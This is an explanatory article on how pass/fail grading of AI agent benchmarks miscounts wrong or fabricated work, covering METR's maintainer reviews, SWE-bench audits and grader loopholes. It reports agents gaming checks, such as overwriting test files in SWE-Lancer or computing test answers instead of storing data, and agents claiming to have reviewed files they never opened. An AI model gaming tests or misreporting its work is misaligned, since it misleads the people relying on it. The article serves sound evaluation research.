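# Pass/fail grading of AI agents: how wrong or fabricated results get counted as successes, and how to score them better

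## What a pass or fail grade records about an agent's run

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running programs or changing database records, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers and buyers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with scoring rules. On many benchmarks, each attempt is graded pass or fail, and the published score is the percentage of passes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe this average success rate as the dominant way to evaluate agents and a clear target for improving them. They also object that it hides differences in how agents fail. Of two agents with the same rate, one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails at random, or one may fail by making a formatting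 error while the other fails by deleting files.

### From a run to one bit

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, executes the actions it proposes and returns the results. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model. A score therefore applies to the specific combination of model and harness that was tested.

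A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its *trajectory* is the full, ordered record of the opening instructions, every message and tool call from the model, and every response from the environment. (Other writers call a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript" or "trace.") The *artifact* is whatever the run leaves behind for grading, such as a code patch, a report or a changed database. The trajectory and artifact may not match. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, though the airline's database may not contain a reservation.

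The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company gives an agent twelve monthly sales files and asks for a report of the year's sales, with a chart and the name of the best month, which is November. The August file is unreadable. Four runs end like this:

- Run A: the agent discloses the gap and gets everything else right.
- Run B: the agent invents a figure for August, so its total is wrong.
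- Run C: the agent discloses the gap but adds up the total wrongly.
- Run D: the agent says it cannot finish and delivers no report.

A *grader* is whatever turns a run into a score. Suppose the company writes a short program that passes a run if it finds a report, a chart and the word "November". Runs A, B and C pass and run D fails, so the success rate is 75%. The program doesn't check the total, so a correct report, an invented figure and a bad sum all pass.

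The search for "November" is text matching, in which a program checks whether the agent's answer equals or contains a stored string. End-state comparison checks the system the agent acted on, for example whether a database now holds the right records. Software tests execute code that the agent wrote. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the artifact or the trajectory and answers a question about it. It can grade free-form work, but its verdict can change from one reading to the next. Evaluators check LLM judges against human review by experts or trained raters, which is slow and expensive. Many benchmarks mix these methods. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and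 colleagues, 2025) lists WebArena, which tests agents on websites, as using text matching, end-state comparison and an LLM judge.

When a run is graded by several checks, the usual binary rule is that it must pass all of them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, applies this rule by multiplying two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two options would save. The run passes if that return is the only change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in the agent's messages. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a pass may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since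 an agent that issued the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy but could still score 1.

Some benchmarks derive the pass or fail grade from a finer score. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives each run a reward between 0 and 1 and counts only a reward of exactly 1 as a full pass. In one setting, the model Sol had a mean reward of 0.638 over 200 runs and fully passed 110 of them (55.0%). *WebArena-Pro* (2026) also gives each run a partial score, equal to the share of requirements it meets, and counts the run as a success only when that share is 1.

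Graders need a rule for runs that leave nothing to grade. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, covers 1,991 runs on existing benchmarks. Of these, 1,911 had a score from the benchmark's own grader, 56 counted as 0 because they left nothing behind, and the remaining 24 had no score. Whether such runs count as failures or are left out matters most when many runs end early. If the company left out run D because there was no report to check, its success rate would rise from 75% to 100%.

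### True and false passes

Whether a grade is right depends on the *success standard*, a written statement, separate from the grader, of what must be true of a run for it to count as a success. Suppose the company's standard requires a correct total for the months that have data and an explicit statement of any gap. The table below classifies the four runs by this standard.

| | Run meets the success standard | Run does not meet it |
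|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes the run** | True pass: run A | False pass: runs B and C |
| **Grader fails the run** | False fail: none | True fail: run D |

One of the four runs succeeded, but three were graded as passes. The reported success rate exceeds the true rate by the number of false passes minus the number of false fails, divided by the number of runs. Here that is 2/4, or 50 percentage points. The two kinds of error can cancel, so a benchmark with equal numbers of each reports the correct success rate even though it misidentifies which runs succeeded.

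A report identical to run A's, except with "Nov." where the program expects "November", would get a false fail. Anthropic describes a real example from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. A grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark. Its score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, so grading alone does not explain the whole increase.

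Zhu and colleagues say a grader has outcome validity when it gives a positive grade if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. False passes and false fails both violate this condition. They also require that an agent be able to succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A task with a shortcut fails this second condition even if the grader is perfect, because an agent can succeed without that ability.

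Many papers call a false pass a "false positive", but in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for teams that build AI products, "positive" means that an error is present, so a false pass would be a false negative.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

An agent's behaviour can vary between runs of the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting, running each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. The gap between a combination's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model's choice of words deterministic, did not remove the variation. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete,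 typically uses eight runs per task, each scored pass or fail.

With repeated runs, the plain success rate (the share of runs that pass) is only one of the available numbers. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task passes, and *pass^k*, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k pass. For k = 1 both equal the success rate. If an agent has made n runs at a task and c of them passed, the estimates for that task are

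$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's figure is their average over all tasks. The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. So pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes, and pass@k is one minus the share that contain only fails. For the four sales runs, n = 4 and c = 3. Of the six possible pairs, three consist of two passes and none of two fails, which makes pass^2 50% and pass@2 100%.

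Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where they tested a model that wrote short Python functions. The model solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure assumes that somebody can pick a working program out of the hundred, which in their words takes an "oracle" that already has the tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service and similar work, where a failed run means a customer was served badly and a later success does not undo that.

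Pass@5 and pass^5 can differ widely. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The success rate alone isn't enough to calculate the other two figures. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of passing every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual values are closer together because the agent passes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

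Pass^k is unreliable when it is estimated from a small number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 8 runs out of 10. Its pass@8 is 100% and its pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too strong, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass eight runs in a row about 17% of the time (0.8^8). The formula is right on average over many samples, but its estimate for a single task varies widely when k is close to n, the number of runs.

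The grader's mistakes also carry over into both measures. A single false pass is enough for pass@k to count a task as solved, so runs B and D alone would make the task count as solved because of the invented August data. A high pass^k means only that the agent satisfies the grader every time, which it can do by repeating the same error.

### The case for a binary grade

The first reasons for grading pass or fail are that it saves effort and gives repeatable results. Yao and colleagues rewrote instructions until each task had only one correct final database, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. This work on the tasks let a simple comparison replace what they call "subjective and noisy human judgments". Automatic grading is almost unavoidable at the scale of the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, which covered 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls. But these advantages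 come more from automating the checks than from having only two grades. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on the command line, derives a strict pass rate and a partial-credit score from the same set of checks, so the finer score needs no second grader. Binary grading doesn't always save effort, either. According to the hamel.dev guide, an LLM judge that returns pass or fail requires more than 100 labelled examples plus weekly maintenance.

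A better argument for requiring every check to pass is that nobody has to decide how much each check is worth. Partial credit requires that decision, and it is hard to defend. The guide on hamel.dev extends the argument to ratings from 1 to 5, because annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose the middle of the scale when unsure, and because detecting a difference takes larger samples. If a composite score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, a team may feel good about it without knowing what improved for users. The guide recommends splitting a vague quality into several yes-or-no checks instead. Someone still has to judge what is important enough to check. The company's program left out the sales total, which in effect gave it a weight of zero.

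Some work has no value until it is finished. Chen and colleagues observe that programmers already judge code this way, since new code usually enters a project only once it passes its tests. They chose not to report the percentage of unit tests that a faulty program passes, as an earlier benchmark had done. The argument for pass/fail grading is strong for a patch or a payment, but it weakens as tasks grow longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks on a computer, averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. It dropped the earlier version's pass/fail scoring because an agent that achieved nothing got the same grade as one that missed a last verification step. The sales report is somewhere in between. Eleven months of correct figures, with a note that August is missing, are useful to a manager who wants to know how the year went, but much less useful to an accountant who has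 to file the annual total.

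## Deciding what must be true of a result before it counts as a success

The manager would accept run A's sales report and the accountant would not, so whoever writes a success standard has to decide how much to demand and on whose behalf. Four standards cover most of the choices that evaluators make:

1. The run satisfies the check that the evaluator wrote.
2. The result is correct: the artifact does what the task required and contains no false statements.
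3. A competent recipient would accept it, meaning that someone who knows the work would use it without repairing it first.
4. The agent also obtained and reported it honestly: it did the work it claims to have done, by permitted means, and disclosed what is missing.

The third standard includes the second, and the fourth includes both.

| Standard | Run A (gap disclosed, rest right) | Run B (August invented) | Run C (gap disclosed, wrong total) | Run D (no report) |
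|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Satisfies the check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Correct | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Acceptable | Manager yes, accountant no | No | No | No |
| 4. Also honest | Manager yes, accountant no | No | No | No |

The success rate is 75% under the first standard and 25% under the second. Under the third and fourth, it is 25% if the report is for the manager and 0% if it is for the accountant. Runs C and D are honest, but the fourth standard also requires a correct and acceptable result.

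### How the standards come apart

Under the first standard, the grader defines success, so a false pass cannot occur. The score is therefore easy to defend, but it may be worthless. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed the tests. The new program no longer stored data. Because the test data followed a predictable pattern, the program could calculate the value each test expected. Nobody had written down that the database must keep the data its users put in it.

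The second standard needs someone to judge what the task required, even in software. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) started from 90 patches to the web framework Django. All passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 60 failed a stricter test suite, so they were labeled wrong. Closer inspection changed eight labels from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

A code change can produce the right output and still be unacceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go in, wrote down what they would require before merging a change. In one task, the agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long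 warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria because those remaining lines will still go to the error output if anyone later changes where the function sends its warnings. Lu and colleagues treat such a fault as a "blocker", unlike minor style problems that would not stop a merge. Opus 4.8 had the best average score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

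The fact that a project merged a change is weak evidence that it should have. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Of these, 18 delivered the gain, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Rejection is also weak evidence that a change was bad. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers reject some contributions only because they look AI-written, and give no reason for most of those they mark as slop. So the third standard has to refer to a recipient who has examined the work properly, and a record of what people accepted can't replace it.

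Honesty needs its own standard because a correct and acceptable artifact may not show how the agent produced it. Suppose run B's invented August figure happened to match the real one. The total would be right and the manager would be happy with the report, but the agent's next guess would probably be wrong. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents review collections of files and compared their final reports with their trajectories. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. When agents claimed more than they had done, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. The unread files presumably explain much of that difference, but a user who knew about them could have read them. FrontierCode now also enforces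 part of the fourth standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the current version, a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution.

### METR's reviews of code that passed its tests

METR has twice measured how much results differ under the first and third standards. Both studies used pull requests, which are changes that a developer submits for a maintainer to review.

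In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests that accompanied the human solutions. It passed them in 38% of runs, with a 95% margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

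METR then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand for five kinds of fault. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood.

| Fault | Of the 4 runs that passed the tests | Of the 11 runs that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Agent wrote too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
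| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 7 |

Three of the four passes stand under the second standard, but all four are false passes under the third. In one, the agent wrote a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji. The function behaved just as the human version did, but it was longer, repeated checks it did not need, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. The average for the four passing runs was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for a whole task.

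Four runs are a small sample for any percentage. METR's own staff judged the patches and estimated the repair times, and they call those estimates very rough. Both projects are unusually strict about documentation and tests. METR also used a basic harness without much tuning, so the result is little evidence of what a better-equipped agent could have done, even at the time.

The second study, from March 2026, is larger and used real maintainers. METR recruited four who work on projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, without knowing who or what had written each patch. The patches came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

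Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the highest rate an agent could reach and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Every human patch passes the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment. On average, the test score exceeded the adjusted merge rate by 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after allowing for noise in the reviews, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

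The division assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good agent patches about as often as good human ones. That may not be true, since reviewers could have recognised some of the human patches from the project's history. METR therefore tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted scores were again about half the test scores, so the gap does not come only from maintainers being strict about finishing touches.

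METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, found only one issue where a valid patch had failed. But *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) later flagged 117 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for tests that may check for more than the task specifies, which makes the assumption look less safe. If more valid patches fail the tests than METR thought, the true gap is smaller.

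The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches fall under two standards. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, which makes them false passes even under the second standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and these fail only the third. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches did not work. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. An ordinary review would have been harsher, because these reviewers were told to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing runs that METR examined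 in 2025.

It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores. The gap itself appeared in every project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the project or the person was stricter.

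METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are unstable because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

METR cautions that the study does not show that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their work after review. The maintainers worked on old issues, without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch. The study also covers only one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

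No one appears to have repeated the exercise with current models. The nearest recent evidence comes from the SWE-CoWork benchmark, which places agents in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. This is a different kind of gap, because the first figure is a share of tests and the second is a share of whole assignments. The second would be lower even if every test were perfect.

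### Shadow evaluations of AI research

Code can be tested, but there is no obvious check for a research paper, and a complete, tidy paper can be wrong in its central argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built on. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the original study without seeing it.

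The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, paid computing time and web access. They did all the engineering themselves, except that the researchers fixed one bug in the harness. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full papers with code to reproduce the results. The reviewers scored the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

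The main objections were to the agents' reasoning. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the paper on detecting changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents also gave up their most ambitious ideas within hours, never started over, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They lost track of instructions too. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

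Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. Subordinate agents did invent or misstate results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The papers therefore resemble run C more than run B, in that the agents were open about the limits of their work but still reached conclusions that were wrong, or at least unsupported. A grader that looked for completed experiments, reproducible numbers and a finished paper would have passed both papers.

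Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team leaders acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate its own development, and that this could influence the work. Still, the low scores and the specific faults make bias an unlikely explanation for the two rejections. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, showed many of the same failures. The study doesn't show how often agents would fail on other questions or with stronger models. The team could not use Anthropic's Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

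### Whether flawed work should count

Benchmark designers have a reasonable case for counting a patch as a success once it passes the tests, whatever a maintainer would think of it. Tests apply the same standard to every agent from year to year, while reviewers are less consistent. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. METR also says that maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code they see, which would make old and new merge rates hard to compare. Standards also vary by project. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better* calls "mergeable" a vague term and describes merging every AI change into a one-person project and dealing with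 the problems later.

Many of the flaws might also disappear if somebody pointed them out. An agent that forgot the documentation can write it when told to, and METR thinks better prompting would likely remove many of the remaining problems, but neither of its studies tested this. The shadow evaluations partly tested it, because the agents there got feedback, though from AI reviewers. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later named. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the weak experiments. Feedback probably helps most when the fault is local and the fix is obvious, as with a missing test, and it did much less to correct a badly chosen method.

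A pass rate doesn't count the time someone must spend finding and repairing flaws in an agent's work. METR's 2025 estimates give a rough sense of how much this matters. A task took a maintainer 78 minutes on average, and repairing a patch that had passed the tests would take 26, so the patch saves time only if reviewing it takes less than 52 minutes. A patch that had failed the tests could also save time, but the estimates imply that repairing it would take about 48 minutes, which leaves about 30 for review. These figures assume that the reviewer finds every flaw.

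A hidden error can do more harm than a missing result. The company knows that run D left it without a report, but the wrong total from run C may go into a budget or a tax return before anyone adds up the column again. The 9 merged speed-ups that brought no significant gain or slowed the software down are a mild example, because people accepted the work and stopped checking it. A grader that gives comparable scores can still let hidden errors through, because it may miss the same error in every agent's work.

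### What the score is for

Much of the disagreement goes away once an evaluator says what the score should estimate. Take run C, the report with a bad sum. If the aim is to find the most an agent can do with good support, it makes sense to tell the agent to check its arithmetic and grade the second attempt. Kirgis and colleagues extended their agents' deadline by 24 hours for this reason. A lenient rule is also the cautious choice when evaluators worry that a model might be able to do something dangerous, because underestimating it is then the worse mistake. Even so, the first standard isn't enough, since a run that only satisfied the check may show no ability to do the task. Counting such runs as successes can change a score greatly. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR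 counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

A buyer who wants to know how useful the agent is needs the third standard, with a named recipient. Run C is then a failure for the manager, but one that takes little work to repair if the manager checks the sum. The buyer learns more from the merge rate and the average repair time together than from either alone. Test scores can still rank agents, as METR accepts, but they do not show what share of real tasks an agent will finish.

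Whether an agent is safe to deploy depends on what happens when nobody checks its work. Judging that requires the fourth standard and a separate count of each kind of failure. Run D is the least harmful of the three failures. Run C is worse because the company will act on a wrong number, although the report includes a warning that August is missing. Run B is the worst because it has no warning and its invented figure looks just like the eleven real ones.

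## Finding out why an automatic check passes wrong work

The company's program passed run B, the report with the invented August figure, because it never checks the total. The agent did not have to trick it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a faulty scoring method can produce a misleading score even when the agent does nothing strategic. To explain a false pass, an evaluator has to find out what the grader compares and what it ignores.

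Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose in July 2025. It covers task validity as well as outcome validity. A task lacks validity if an agent can pass it by taking a shortcut. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. The checklist also covers reporting, which includes whether developers disclose the flaws they could not remove and estimate their effect. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

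### How each kind of grader errs

A program that searches for the string "November" also accepts "November was not the best month" and a report that names all twelve months. In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks use text copied from the database as the expected answer, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass them. WebArena's text matching also ignores irrelevant additions, and its LLM judge accepts an empty reply when the stored answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Comparing the whole answer with the stored string stops agents from passing by listing every option, but it also fails correct answers that include a few harmless extra words.

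End-state comparison is unreliable when the correct outcome is no change. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

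The successor, τ²-bench, still has this problem. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built test cases for 146 of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks. On 23 airline tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33 tasks, the grader failed the agent that did nothing, but it passed at least one near miss. A near miss is a run that skips one required step or gets one value slightly wrong. On average, the grader caught only 53% of the near misses on those 33 tasks.

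Graders can also pass wrong work when they check for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent uses the SLEEP command to make a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. The grader only searched the database log for a SLEEP command, which can appear there even if the database never executed it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. When they closed a second loophole, which let agents contact a forbidden server directly instead of making the application do it, success rates fell by 10 points.

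A grading script written for a single task can fail to check the task's central requirement. Zhang and colleagues examined the graders for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The grader for a task that involved loading transactions into a database compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction went to "unknown customer". Another grader, for an analysis of survival times, searched the agent's script for five text patterns but never ran the script, so it passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

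A test suite checks only the cases its writers thought of. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench task about a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The function had to handle missing values in either input, but the test covered only data with missing values in both. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from x and y separately. It passed the test, but it stops with an error when only one input has missing values. Even carefully written test suites can miss cases. DeepSWE's developers wrote their tests by hand so that any working solution would pass. Zhang and colleagues deleted one block of changes at a time from each correct patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

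Random-input testing, or fuzz testing, runs the agent's program and a correct program on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. It can pass a wrong program if the inputs don't affect the correct output. For example, the function ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returned zero would pass any test that used only negative inputs. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Its random tests changed the numbers in the input but never the input's shape or layout in memory. Programs that would break on other shapes or layouts passed, and Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

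LLM judges can be given the right instructions and still apply them inconsistently. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one LLM judge for all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge identical input twice at temperature zero, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

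### The audits of SWE-bench

Yu and colleagues looked for wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench. They had a language model write additional tests, for about $1.60 per task, and ran them on both the human reference patch and the agents' passing patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been insufficient. They found insufficient tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also fixed the program that reads test results from log files, because it had treated lines of description as test names. Together, the new tests and the fix exposed 176 wrong patches that had passed in Lite and 169 in Verified.

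Yu and colleagues report that ranks changed for 18 of 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%). Later papers describe this result inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues write that 24% of the top 50 positions are wrong, while a 2026 paper on robotics refers to changed scores, not ranks, for 24–41% of entries. On Lite, scores changed more often than ranks did, with 38 of the 44 entries losing points. Most of the losses were small, but small errors can reorder a leaderboard when its entries are close. On Verified, the leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher than the number found, because the method works only on tasks that some agent had already passed and finds only the faults that its new tests happen to trigger.

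Tests can also fail correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so working patches without a function of that name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

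These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the 500. The selection also provides little evidence about false passes, since models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests.

Overly strict tests can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django. Its patch may well be correct, but the pass is poor evidence of programming ability, so the task fails the condition of task validity. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type.

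It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. Such flaws mostly cause false fails, so the 30% is not a rate of false passes. According to Neuronfeed, human reviewers flagged 9.4% of tasks for tests that covered too little, which lets wrong work pass. OpenAI's AI agents flagged only 4.1% for this flaw, which suggests that an automatic audit can miss many lenient tests.

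Neuronfeed also reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If that score and the 30% figure for broken tasks refer to the same set of tasks, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. Removing broken tasks can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing the raw score alongside one that excludes the flagged tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra also wants leaderboards to publish their audit results, the hidden requirements in their tests and their checks for leaked solutions.

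### Faults in grading robots and computer use

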